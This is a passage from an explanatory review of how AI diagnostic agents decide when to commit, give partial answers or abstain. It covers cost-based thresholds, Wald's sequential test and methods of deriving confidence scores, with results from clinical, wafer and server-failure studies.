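Researchers tested Selective Abstraction on five models, using two sets of factual writing tasks, and compared it with deleting uncertain claims. Averaged over the range of thresholds, its error rate was 21% lower than with deletion on biographies and 13% lower on questions about other subjects. The largest improvement was 36%, for GPT-5.2. Letting the model freely rewrite each uncertain claim worked almost as well. Selective Abstraction beat free rewriting by only 7% and 8% on average on the two sets, and did very slightly worse for one model on the biographies.

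An incorrect claim with a high score still passes unchanged, so the method depends on the quality of the scores. The tests covered encyclopaedic facts, which an automated checker compared with Wikipedia. Goren and colleagues note that medical text would need its own measures of error and usefulness.

### Partial answers and pairs of candidates

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three possible outcomes, called Answer, Partial and Abstain. The agent looks up to eight diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms and gives them equal weight. It then asks up to five yes-or-no questions, each chosen to narrow the list as much as possible, and removes every diagnosis that doesn't fit the reply. If one diagnosis remains, the outcome is Answer. If several remain and no useful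 questions are left, the agent looks for a family of diseases that includes at least half of the original candidates. The outcome is Partial if it finds one and Abstain if it doesn't.

The agent has a confidence threshold of 0.95, but the exact value has almost no effect. When two diagnoses remain, each always has a weight of 0.50, so no diagnosis passes the threshold until only one is left. A threshold of 0.50 or 0.99 would give the same decisions, so an operator who lowered it to 0.50 would not get more specific answers. Abbasian and colleagues say that the weights aren't calibrated clinical probabilities.

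The agent was tested on 1,034 cases from simulated patients, with five language models writing the final response. Without follow-up questions, the models' first diagnosis was in the right broad category in 75% to 84% of cases but named the exact disease in at most 11%. With follow-up questions, the category was right in 89% to 91% of cases and the exact disease in 58% to 71%. The agent abstained in only 35 cases, so the improvement came almost entirely from the extra information.

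With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent's first diagnosis was exactly right in 70.1% of cases and in the right category in 90.8%, a ratio of 0.77. If a general answer is worth 0.4, the formula shows that naming the disease every time beats always naming the category when c is below about 1.6. Before the agent asked questions, the ratio for the same model was only 0.02, so the general answer would have been better even with no penalty for errors. The exact scores are probably too low, since the test required a literal match with the reference name. But the simulated patients always answered correctly, which real patients won't.

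The results don't show how useful the Partial outcome is. When the agent reached it, the final model still had to rank specific diagnoses by likelihood, so no one measured the value of reporting the family alone.

Another option is to give two specific candidates. Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, do this for silicon wafers, the discs that are cut into computer chips. Their classifier uses the pattern of faulty chips on a wafer to choose among eight defect types and "no pattern". If the top score is at least 0.95, it reports one class. If the score is lower but the two leading classes are defects with similar shapes, it reports both. Otherwise it refers the wafer to an engineer.

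| Outcome | Share of wafers | First choice right | Right class among top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 94.2% | 99.75% | not reported |
| Two classes | 1.9% | 77.1% | 95.2% |
| Referral | 3.8% | 74.1% | 96.1% |

About 85% of the test wafers had no defect pattern, which makes the high accuracy in the first row easier to reach. The last row looks odd because the top two classes included the right one slightly more often for the referred wafers than for the pairs. In most of the referred cases the right class was "no pattern", and Chu and Chung decided that "either a scratch or nothing" doesn't help enough to count as a diagnosis. When they instead accepted any two classes whose scores added up to 0.95, the classifier gave more than twice as many pairs, but only a quarter of them named two actual defects, so a probable pair, like a general answer, can still be of little use.

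Chu and Chung also compared costs, assigning a cost of 10 to a wrong automatic diagnosis and 1 to a full review. When checking a pair cost 0.2, allowing pairs reduced the average cost per wafer from 0.081 to 0.066. They added no cost when a pair left out the right class, which happened in about 5% of pairs. Adding the full 10 for each of these would raise the average to about 0.075, still below the cost without pairs. All of these costs are assumptions and don't come from a factory.

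With these costs, Chow's rule would set the threshold for an automatic diagnosis at 0.90 if full review were the only alternative. If a pair that costs 0.2 to check were also available and always contained the right class, a single diagnosis would need a probability above 0.98. Adding a useful intermediate answer therefore raises the threshold for a specific one.

### Can one number express costs that differ by disease or fault?

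All of these formulas assign one penalty to every error of a given kind, but the actual harm varies widely, so a threshold that suits one decision can be dangerous for another. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) contrast treating malaria, which doctors may do even when the disease isn't very probable, with giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, for which they want to be almost certain.

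Chow's rule can deal with some of this. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of abstaining, and therefore the threshold, varies from case to case. For example, an agent could use a lower threshold at night, when no specialist is available to take over. An operator can also set a separate threshold for each diagnosis. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommends this for another reason, which is that a single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

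Separate thresholds don't solve the whole problem, because the harm depends on what the patient actually has as well as on the diagnosis given. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and an agent gives "indigestion" a confidence score of 0.90 for two patients with chest pain. For the first, the remaining 0.10 is a strained muscle, and missing it carries a penalty of 1, so answering "indigestion" has an expected value of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. For the second, the remaining 0.10 is a heart attack, and missing it carries a penalty of 50, so the expected value is 0.90 − 5 = −4.10. The agent should answer only in the first case, but no threshold on the score can separate the two because the diagnosis and score are identical. A threshold of 0.98 for everyone would protect the second patient but needlessly withhold the first patient's diagnosis.

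The full solution is to rate the harm of every possible mistake and choose the answer with the lowest average harm. With ten hypotheses, that means 90 ratings. A simpler approach is to keep the ordinary threshold and add a limit for each of a few dangerous conditions. For example, a limit of about 2% for heart attack would prevent the agent from settling on indigestion when the probability of a heart attack is higher than that. Checking whether an agent's scores are accurate at such low probabilities would take many cases.

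The costs are also usually unknown in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), which describes a method that instead limits how often the system may abstain on each class. To estimate the costs, Jacobs and colleagues asked groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, to divide 100 points among the possible harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly.

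The four groups ended up with thresholds between 50% and 53% for treating drug-resistant tuberculosis. When two of the groups instead decided whether to treat a series of described patients, their choices implied a threshold of 36%. For switching HIV patients to a second-line treatment, one group arrived at 24% and another at 42%. In Chow's terms, the first group considered an unnecessary switch about a third as harmful as a missed one, and the second considered it about 70% as harmful.

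Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, also criticise the original medical model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values and preferences. Two patients with the same disease and the same test results may reasonably want different thresholds if one fears the treatment more. An operator who sets one threshold for an agent makes that choice for both patients.

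## How much evidence to demand before committing

An agent can use Chow's rule to decide what to do based on the probabilities it already has. If it can still run tests, it may be able to change those probabilities before deciding. But every test takes time, and many reveal nothing new, so the agent also needs a rule for when to stop testing.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for when to stop gathering evidence during the Second World War. His sequential test compares two hypotheses and adds up the evidence until one is far enough ahead.

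The likelihood ratio measures evidence by dividing the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a disk check reports errors on 75% of failing disks and on 25% of healthy disks with corrupted metadata. An error report favours "failing disk" by 3 to 1. A clean report favours "corrupted metadata" by the same ratio, because 75% of the healthy disks pass the check and only 25% of the failing ones do.

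The ratios of independent results multiply. Two error reports favour a failing disk by 9 to 1 and three by 27 to 1, while a clean report cancels an error report. (Wald added the logarithms of the ratios, which comes to the same thing.) The agent stops when the combined ratio reaches a boundary, and the boundary depends on the error rates the operator will tolerate. Let α be the tolerated chance of reporting a failing disk when the metadata is corrupted, and β the tolerated chance of the opposite mistake. The agent reports a failing disk once the ratio rises to about

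(1 − β) / α

and corrupted metadata once it falls to about

β / (1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the upper boundary is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the agent needs three agreeing results. With both at 1%, the boundary is 99, and the agent needs five because four give only 81 to 1.

Real results seldom all agree. Because opposite results cancel, the agent needs a lead of three or five, and building that lead takes longer than three or five tests:

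| Tolerated error rate | Boundary | Lead needed | Average number of tests | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 3 | 5.6 | 3.6% |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 5 | 9.9 | 0.4% |

The strength of each test matters even more than the tolerated error rate. If each result favoured one hypothesis by only 1.5 to 1, the agent would need eight more results favouring one hypothesis than the other to meet the 5% limit, which would take 37 tests on average. A single result at 20 to 1 would meet the same limit.

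When the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.95, so Wald's boundary and a confidence threshold of 0.95 are the same rule. The rules differ when one hypothesis is rare. If 10% of such incidents involve a failing disk, three error reports raise the probability of a failing disk to only 0.75, and the agent needs five reports to pass 0.95.

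### Assumptions that agents break

Wald's test needs independent results and known likelihoods, and one of the two hypotheses has to be true. An agent that compares two wrong explanations can still reach a boundary and report one of them.

An agent becomes overconfident when it counts dependent results as independent. Suppose the result of a disk check favours a failing disk by 3 to 1. The agent runs the check three times, but the tool rereads the same stored log each time. Starting from even odds, the probability of a failing disk is still only 75%, but an agent that counts three separate results calculates odds of 27 to 1 and stops testing at 96%.

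Language models don't reliably add up evidence the way the test requires. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, used 1,050 published case reports to measure when models commit. The model sees ten candidate diagnoses and receives one finding at a time. After each finding it must either wait or give a final answer. Shuffling the earlier findings changed 29% to 53% of the outcomes, depending on the model.

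Some of that change is legitimate, because even under Wald's test a different order can bring the total to a boundary sooner. The more informative cases are those in which a model kept waiting under both orders until it had seen exactly the same findings. Its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were then nearly the same, as they should be, but for eight of the nine models, 6% to 21% of the final outcomes still differed.

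Feng and colleagues also added either a repeated finding or an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather. Neither adds new evidence, so neither should change the decision. In 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, the model's next response differed depending on which one was added.

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an agent must also predict what result each hypothesis implies. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found that models struggle with this. They asked seven models to find a hidden fault in simulated 20-gene networks, and later gave them experiment logs that included a result distinguishing the true fault from a rival. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the log listed the reading expected under each fault, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out those readings themselves.

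The models also treated uninformative results as evidence. When two faults predicted almost the same reading, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the correct answer was "uninformative". The models usually picked the fault whose predicted reading was numerically closer to the actual one, and got only 30% to 53% of these items right.

Some designers keep the form of Wald's test and set the ratios by hand. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that test new software by clicking through it. When such an agent fails to complete a task, either the software is broken or the agent made a mistake. DiagEval runs follow-up checks and updates a score for "broken software" after each one. A failure on an exact repeat raises the score more than a failure on an alternative route. Hong and colleagues point out that the score isn't a calibrated probability. A stopping threshold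 on the score therefore has no known error rate, and an operator can learn what the threshold misses only by trying it on cases with known answers.

### What agents lose by answering early

Feng and colleagues marked the point in each test case at which the findings first rule out all but one of the ten diagnoses. Three models from different companies had to agree on that point independently. On average, this point came after 21 of 26 findings. Human reviewers checked 200 of the cases and judged that 94% were marked accurately.

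Each model had instructions to answer as soon as the evidence singled out one diagnosis. The nine models answered before that point in 16% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Lengthy reasoning before each decision made early answers more common in all seven models tested with and without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 29%.

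A lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. When a model had answered a case early and wrongly, the researchers showed it the findings up to the marked point. It then ranked the right diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases.

To measure how much answering early hurts performance, Feng and colleagues built a gate that blocks answers before the marked point. The gate deletes each blocked answer from the conversation and delivers the next finding. From the marked point on, the model can answer or keep waiting. They applied the gate to every case that a model had originally answered early, whether correctly or not. The table shows results for four of the nine models.

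| Model | Early answers in 1,050 cases | Right without the gate | Right with the gate | Gain over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 points |

Across all nine models, the gate raised accuracy on these cases by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. It made a model lose a correct diagnosis in only 2% to 6% of these cases.

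No operator could deploy this gate, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. The choice of cases also favours waiting. The researchers kept only cases with a clear turning point, and published case reports usually end with a decisive test, which many patients and failed servers never get.

An agent can also wait too long. Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in 11% of cases, but in 60% it never answered, even after the last finding. It got 34% of the cases right, the lowest score of the five models in that comparison.

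A simpler way to stop early answers is to hold back the question. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 medical cases into pieces and showed the pieces one at a time to 11 models. In one version, the model saw the question first and was told to wait until it had enough information. More than 55% of the answers still came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered almost every case before seeing any clinical information. When the question came after the last piece instead, accuracy was on average 20.1 percentage points higher than for the first answers in the question-first version.

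How much accuracy an agent loses by answering early depends on whether it can revise its answer. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time. It revised many of them as more information arrived, and its final answers were right 94.8% of the time, nearly matching the 95.0% it reached when it saw the question last. For a strong model, an early answer does little harm if nobody acts on it. Weaker models recovered less of the lost accuracy. Med42-70B rose from 38.5% to 68.3%, but reached 79.0% when it saw the question last.

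Fang and colleagues also found that certain kinds of evidence prompt a model to answer. In 249 cases with laboratory results, they varied the turn in which those results appeared. When the results came in the second turn, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer in that turn in 75% of cases, compared with 14% when they came in the fifth. Part of the drop occurred because the model had already answered many of the cases by the fifth turn. But early laboratory results also prompted answers for 45.5% of the patients whose diagnoses don't mainly depend on them, and those answers were wrong more often. An operator who controls the order of tests could delay the one most likely to prompt a premature answer.

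### Stopping rules an agent can apply

A working agent has to decide when to commit based on what it can observe, most obviously its own confidence. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that questions a simulated patient. After each reply, the agent lists three diagnoses and scores its confidence in each. It stops when any score reaches 95% or after 20 turns. The researchers chose the threshold using 300 validation cases.

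They then removed the threshold and made every consultation run for 20 turns. Average accuracy was 51.6%, against 51.7% with the rule, which had ended consultations after 16.3 turns on average. The rule thus saved almost four questions per patient without lowering average accuracy. But the same threshold was slightly too loose for some cases and slightly too strict for others. With the extra questions, accuracy rose by 2.4 and 2.8 points on the two sets of cases drawn from published reports, and fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points on the other three sets.

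The result shows that the questions after the stopping point didn't help on average. Sanghvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the stopping rule is well calibrated, but an agent whose "95%" diagnoses were right only 60% of the time could pass the same test if further questions wouldn't have helped it. Their agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and was right only 66.8% of the time even with the complete case, so no stopping rule could have corrected the remaining third.

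The rule also failed when the researchers changed how the agent produced its confidence scores. They added a panel of ten simulated physicians, nine of them specialists, who each proposed diagnoses from the same conversation. When several named the same disease, the combined confidence rose and the consultation ended sooner, and overall accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.1%. Because the ten opinions came from one model and one conversation, they weren't independent, and 95% confidence now reflected less evidence than before.

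Another approach makes the agent justify its diagnosis before it can commit. Feng and colleagues built a gate that does this without needing the marked point. When the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model reviews it. The reviewer must quote findings that favour the diagnosis over its rivals and state whether any missing information could change the choice. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record. If the review fails, the agent waits for the next finding. The system also supplies reference notes, compiled from other case reports, on how to tell similar diseases apart.

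Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points across five models. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.8, which had often failed to give an answer, and little of that gain came from the review. In a test on 200 cases, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0% when the researchers shortened the record of its past actions and changed the response format, without adding notes or a reviewer. Adding both raised its accuracy by another 11.5 points. For the other four models, the notes and the reviewer together added 16.5 to 25.5 points, and the notes contributed more than the reviewer.

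*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must justify its diagnoses of failures in a large data centre. The agent breaks each hypothesis into checkable claims. For a disk fault, one claim might be that write delays began before the application slowed. Expert agents examine the claims and return "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient". A hypothesis gains a point for each supporting verdict and loses one for each contradiction. The agent may mark a case as resolved only if the leading hypothesis has strong support, no serious conflicts and no missing evidence that would separate it from its rivals. The hypothesis must also have adequate justification coverage, meaning that the expert agents have assessed enough of its claims.

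This coverage is different from the share of cases answered, and it is a stricter requirement than the η rule in Graph of States, which only counts supporting evidence. But an "insufficient" verdict also counts as an assessment, so the agent can reach full coverage by looking everywhere and finding nothing. The other conditions must then stop it from committing.

On 66 real incidents, the researchers compared the agent with a matched control that lacked the whole justification mechanism:

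| | Control | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Completed cases | 65 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Tool calls per case | 23.5 | 33.7 |
| Time per case | 316 seconds | 457 seconds |

A language model scored outcomes by comparing each diagnosis with an engineer's account of the incident. The 6.7-point improvement came with 43% more tool calls, so some of it may be due to the extra investigation rather than the stricter conditions for closing a case.

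In one incident, a surge of connections overloaded a machine and also produced storage symptoms. The control diagnosed a saturated disk and closed the case. The full system left the case unresolved. It favoured an overloaded application as the cause, kept two alternatives open and named the check that would help decide between them, so an engineer could continue the investigation from there.

The coverage requirement may contribute little. Bi and colleagues tested the system on ten incidents, removing one part at a time. The full system's outcome score was 53.6. The score was 54.1 without the coverage gate and 45.9 without the claim-by-claim verdicts. Ten incidents are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that checking the claims improves the diagnosis more than counting how many the agent has checked.

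### More evidence, same wrong diagnosis

Stopping too soon does not seem to be the main reason agents failed in the 420 sessions that Gogleva and colleagues studied with their simulated gene networks. Models that experimented more tended to diagnose better than other models, but within each model, the number of experiments was unrelated to success (r = −0.05). Sessions above a model's median number of experiments ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, and those below it 29%.

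In networks where an experiment could distinguish the true fault from the other candidates, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions. They diagnosed only 30% of those sessions correctly, even though they typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing the decisive result. One agent tested a gene three times, and each result was evidence against it. The agent then ran another 14 experiments and still named that gene as the fault.

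Studies of server failures show the same thing. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) analysed 5,000 investigations by AI agents. Designs that kept querying as evidence came in found the faulty service in 78% to 80% of cases, compared with 47% for one that answered as soon as it could. Within a given design, however, failed investigations were longer. With Claude Code, they averaged 63 rounds, compared with 51 for successful ones. Investigations of difficult incidents need more rounds and fail more often, which could hide some benefit from persistence. But the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used fewer rounds than Qwen3.5-Plus in the same framework (31 against 45) and was right more often (90% against 79%). It followed up at least some of what the previous query had revealed in 54% of rounds, compared with 25% for Qwen.

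An agent can consider the true cause of a failure and still blame something else. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents different sets of tools to diagnose 375 failures in three software systems. In the two smaller systems, an agent with only basic access to measurements failed to consider the true cause in at most 2.4% of runs, but it blamed the wrong service in 44% of runs on one system and 26% on the other. So in at least nine out of ten wrong diagnoses, it had considered the true cause and rejected it or ranked it lower.

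Extra evidence sometimes led these agents to abandon a correct answer. With a tool that recommends a likely cause, the agent was right 82.8% of the time. Adding tools for detecting and analysing anomalies lowered accuracy to 78.2%. The recommendation hardly changed, but the agent dropped a correct one in 9.3% of runs, up from 4.2%, and replaced a wrong one with the right cause in only 3.8%, up from 2.7%. Tools that showed the raw measurements worked better, with 83.6% accuracy, because the agent mostly used them to inspect the causes already on the list.

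MeDxAgent showed a similar weakness when the researchers added a component that pointed out gaps in the evidence. The agent obtained more information from the patient, but its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6%, apparently because it used the new questions to try to confirm its leading diagnosis. Accuracy also depended on when the agent began choosing questions to separate its leading candidates. It was 52.8% when the agent began in turn 10, but only 34.7% when it began in turn 2, because its first candidates were often all wrong.

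### When to wait and when to run a better test

Waiting works when informative results are coming and the agent will use them properly. This was true in Feng and colleagues' cases, where the next finding arrived whatever the agent did. But an agent investigating a server gets only the results it requests, and if it requests the wrong ones, a stricter threshold just makes it request more of them.

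The payoffs from Chow's rule show how much the choice of test matters. Suppose "corrupted metadata" has a probability of 0.60 and "failing disk" 0.40, and a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. The threshold is then 0.80, so the agent can't commit yet. The table gives the average score if the agent gathers evidence first and then makes the best decision, with no points deducted for testing.

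| Evidence gathered | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the agent abstains) | 0 |
| One result at 3 to 1 | 0.05 |
| Three independent results at 3 to 1 | 0.39 |
| One result at 20 to 1 | 0.76 |

One strong test provides about twice as much evidence as three weak ones combined. If the three weak results all came from the same log, together they would provide no more evidence than a single weak result.

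DiagEval's results support choosing a new test over repeating an old one. In one example, an agent failed to upvote a post, and a plain retry followed nearly the same path and failed again. DiagEval's diagnosis was that the agent probably hadn't seen the whole page. It directed the agent to look further, and the upvote then worked, raising the count from 1,500 to 1,501. Across two sets of software tests, such targeted checks corrected 46% to 62% of the cases in which the agent had wrongly blamed the software, compared with 17.5% to 46% for methods based on retrying.

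A good test is one for which the leading hypotheses predict different results, but agents seldom look for one. In the gene networks, 24% of the experiments they chose could separate the true fault from a rival, only slightly more than the 19% expected from random choice. Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty gene diagnosed the fault 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Gogleva and colleagues caution that an agent may test a gene more thoroughly because it already suspects that gene, so testing in both directions may not fully explain the higher success rate.

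Agents that diagnose server faults often skip routine tests. Lu and colleagues examined 154 wrong diagnoses and found that Qwen had not compared the system with its healthy state in 52% of its failures. In 68%, its diagnosis included a fault spreading from one service to another, but it had not tested that connection. Sonnet skipped these checks less often, in 26% and 54% of its failures. An operator could require both checks before an agent commits to a cause, which would target these errors more directly than requiring a higher confidence score.

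Sometimes no further test will help. In 7 of the 60 gene networks, at least one rival fault would have produced the same results as the true one in every permitted experiment, so requiring more evidence would only use up the budget. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave their system complete cases with nothing further to reveal. All five models were more accurate without the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.6% without it and 69.8% with it, because answers the reviewer withheld counted as wrong and there were no later findings that could justify releasing them. Once the agent has run every test that could separate its leading candidates, it should stop testing and use its current probabilities to choose between a specific answer, a general one and none.

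## Where the confidence score comes from

An agent needs a probability for each hypothesis to choose between a specific answer, a general one and none. A language model doesn't supply these probabilities automatically. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and designers have to derive a confidence score from that process. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, read the probabilities of its answer tokens, compare several answers to the same case, have a model judge the answer, or train a classifier on the model's internal activity. (MoBayes computes its probabilities instead.) A threshold of 0.90 can mean something different with each method.

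### Ranking and calibration in ten cases

The table shows ten invented diagnoses, six right and four wrong, with scores from two imaginary methods.

| Case | Diagnosis | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Right | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Right | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Right | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Right | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 7 | Right | 0.93 | 0.40 |
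| 8 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Score A ranks the cases well. Its four highest values all belong to correct diagnoses, and a threshold of 0.96 accepts only those four. But if an operator sets the threshold at 0.90, expecting nine in ten answers to be correct, only six in ten are.

Score B is perfectly calibrated, since four of the five diagnoses at 0.80 are right and two of the five at 0.40. But even its best threshold passes all five cases at 0.80, one of which is wrong. An operator who can't accept that error is better off with Score A, as long as someone has checked enough past cases to learn that its threshold should be 0.96.

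The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. The ten cases contain 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong diagnosis. Score A ranks the right one higher in 22 of them, failing only where case 5 outscores cases 6 and 7, so its AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Score B ranks the right one higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

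Expected calibration error measures how closely scores match accuracy. It groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its accuracy. Score A's values all fall in one group between 0.90 and 1, with a mean of 0.945 and an accuracy of 0.60, so its error is 0.345. Score B's error is 0.

### Scores from a single answer

The simplest method is to have the model state how confident it is. Graph of States and MeDxAgent both get their scores this way. The method works with any model, but the score is generated text, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the model is right. Rewording the request can also change the score, which can affect how often the model abstains.

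Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested the stated confidence of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. The confidence scores fell at two extreme values, and the models were wrong about equally often at both. A threshold between the two would have withheld answers without making the remaining ones more accurate.

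A designer can instead use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The usual score is their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they contain more tokens. For example, if a model writes "appendicitis" in three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.99 and 0.99, the score is the cube root of their product, 0.73. But the model had only a 40% chance of starting on this diagnosis, and the other two tokens, which raise the score, only finish the word.

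Synonyms can make the confidence score too low. A model that is almost sure of the disease may give "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" a probability of 0.45 each, so either answer looks doubtful on its own.

A fixed list of options avoids both problems. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* when they ran their clinical agent on a general-purpose language model. They labelled each option with a single-token code, read the probability of each code and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The weakness of rescaling is that the probabilities add up to 1 even if the right disease isn't on the list. An "other" option helps if the model uses it.

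Token probabilities don't necessarily rank answers well either. In the arithmetic test, Goel and colleagues used them to predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer. For the three measures with detailed results, AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.62.

### Repeated answers, judges and internal activity

A designer measures agreement by running the model several times on the same case. The score can be the share of runs that give the same diagnosis. ConsistencyDx, which the clinical agent MIRA-v2 uses, instead converts five answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measures how similar they are, so that synonyms count as agreement. Five runs take about five times as much compute as one. Like the opinions of MeDxAgent's simulated physicians, the runs aren't independent, so the model can make the same mistake in all of them.

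A judge receives the evidence and the proposed diagnosis, and returns a verdict or a probability that the diagnosis is right. In the least expensive version, the model judges its own answer. In *EVADE*, Raiaan and Fahad (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, on three sets of questions about medical scans and tissue samples. Self-checking raised the expected calibration error on all three sets, from 0.24–0.39 to 0.46–0.52. On two of them, though, the self-check scores ranked the answers better than the model's ordinary confidence did, so an operator could have used them to sort answers but not to estimate the success rate.

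Raiaan and Fahad think the self-check was overconfident because a model tends to approve its own answer without properly examining the image again. A different model might catch more errors, although two models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. The second model can also have its own biases. For example, the grader in Luo and colleagues' study favoured longer answers.

The last method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A designer records them for many cases with known outcomes and trains a classifier to predict the outcome from them. This requires access to the activations, which companies rarely give for closed models.

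Goel and colleagues trained such a classifier to detect the planted arithmetic errors. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in all five model versions they tested, and it still worked well on types of error left out of its training. But when they used the same classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong, its AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. A classifier trained directly on final answers might do better. The result still matters for diagnosis because detecting a faulty laboratory value doesn't show whether the diagnosis is wrong, since the agent may have reached the right one from other evidence.

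### One extra question after a clinical work-up

In November 2026, Bao and colleagues tested a form of self-judgement on records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of 12 diseases, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a heart attack. The agent, Decision2Care, chooses from menus and writes no text. At each step, a decision model called Jev gives a probability for every option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The agent takes the most probable next action, and it requests an individual laboratory test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. "Final diagnosis" is one of the possible next actions, so the work-up normally ends when it becomes the most probable.

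The agent then sees the name of its proposed diagnosis and the evidence it has retrieved, and answers one more yes-or-no question about whether that was the main diagnosis for the admission. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the confidence score. The score only helps determine which diagnoses to hand to a clinician, not when to stop testing.

Bao and colleagues compared this score with ConsistencyDx, running MIRA-v2 five times per patient with each of three language models. The last column gives the number of errors among each system's 269 most confident cases.

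| System | Runs per patient | Cost for all patients | AUROC | Errors in 269 surest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 1 | $1.31 | 0.831 | 4 |
| MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | $103 | 0.830 | 9 |
| MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | 5 | $346 | 0.827 | 5 |
| MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | $399 | 0.870 | 3 |

The differences in AUROC between Decision2Care and the others could be due to chance. Asking one question after one work-up therefore did about as well as running five complete work-ups, at roughly a hundredth of the cost or less. However, Claude Sonnet 5's diagnoses were right more often, at 91.7% on average compared with 86.5% for Decision2Care.

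The researchers set Decision2Care's threshold at 0.70 so that about half the cases would pass. In the first run, 269 cases passed (49.3% coverage), and the agent diagnosed 265 of them correctly, a selective accuracy of 98.5%. Without a threshold, it was right in 87.0% of cases in the same run. Much of this success came from appendicitis, which made up 130 of the cases that passed, all diagnosed correctly. Among patients with the other 11 diseases, coverage was only 35% and selective accuracy 97%. A hospital that sees fewer cases of appendicitis could therefore expect fewer diagnoses to pass the same threshold.

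Bao and colleagues evaluated the score only as a ranking and say that a hospital would need to check its calibration on its own patients. Their counts show that the agent was underconfident about the 277 cases it handed over. All of them had a score below 0.70, so fewer than 70% of the diagnoses should have been right if the scores had been calibrated, but 210 (76%) were right. An operator who chose 0.70 by Chow's rule would therefore have sent some diagnoses to clinicians unnecessarily.

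#### When evidence is missing or misleading

A useful confidence score should fall when the evidence gets worse. To test this, the researchers ran the agent five more times without the patient's history. In another five runs, they kept the history but replaced the results that had confirmed each disease with normal ones. For a patient with pancreatitis, for example, they changed the pancreatic enzyme results to normal. The threshold stayed at 0.70. The first row below is the original run, and the others are averages over five runs.

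| Evidence | Accuracy without a threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 87.0% | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Confirming results made normal | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

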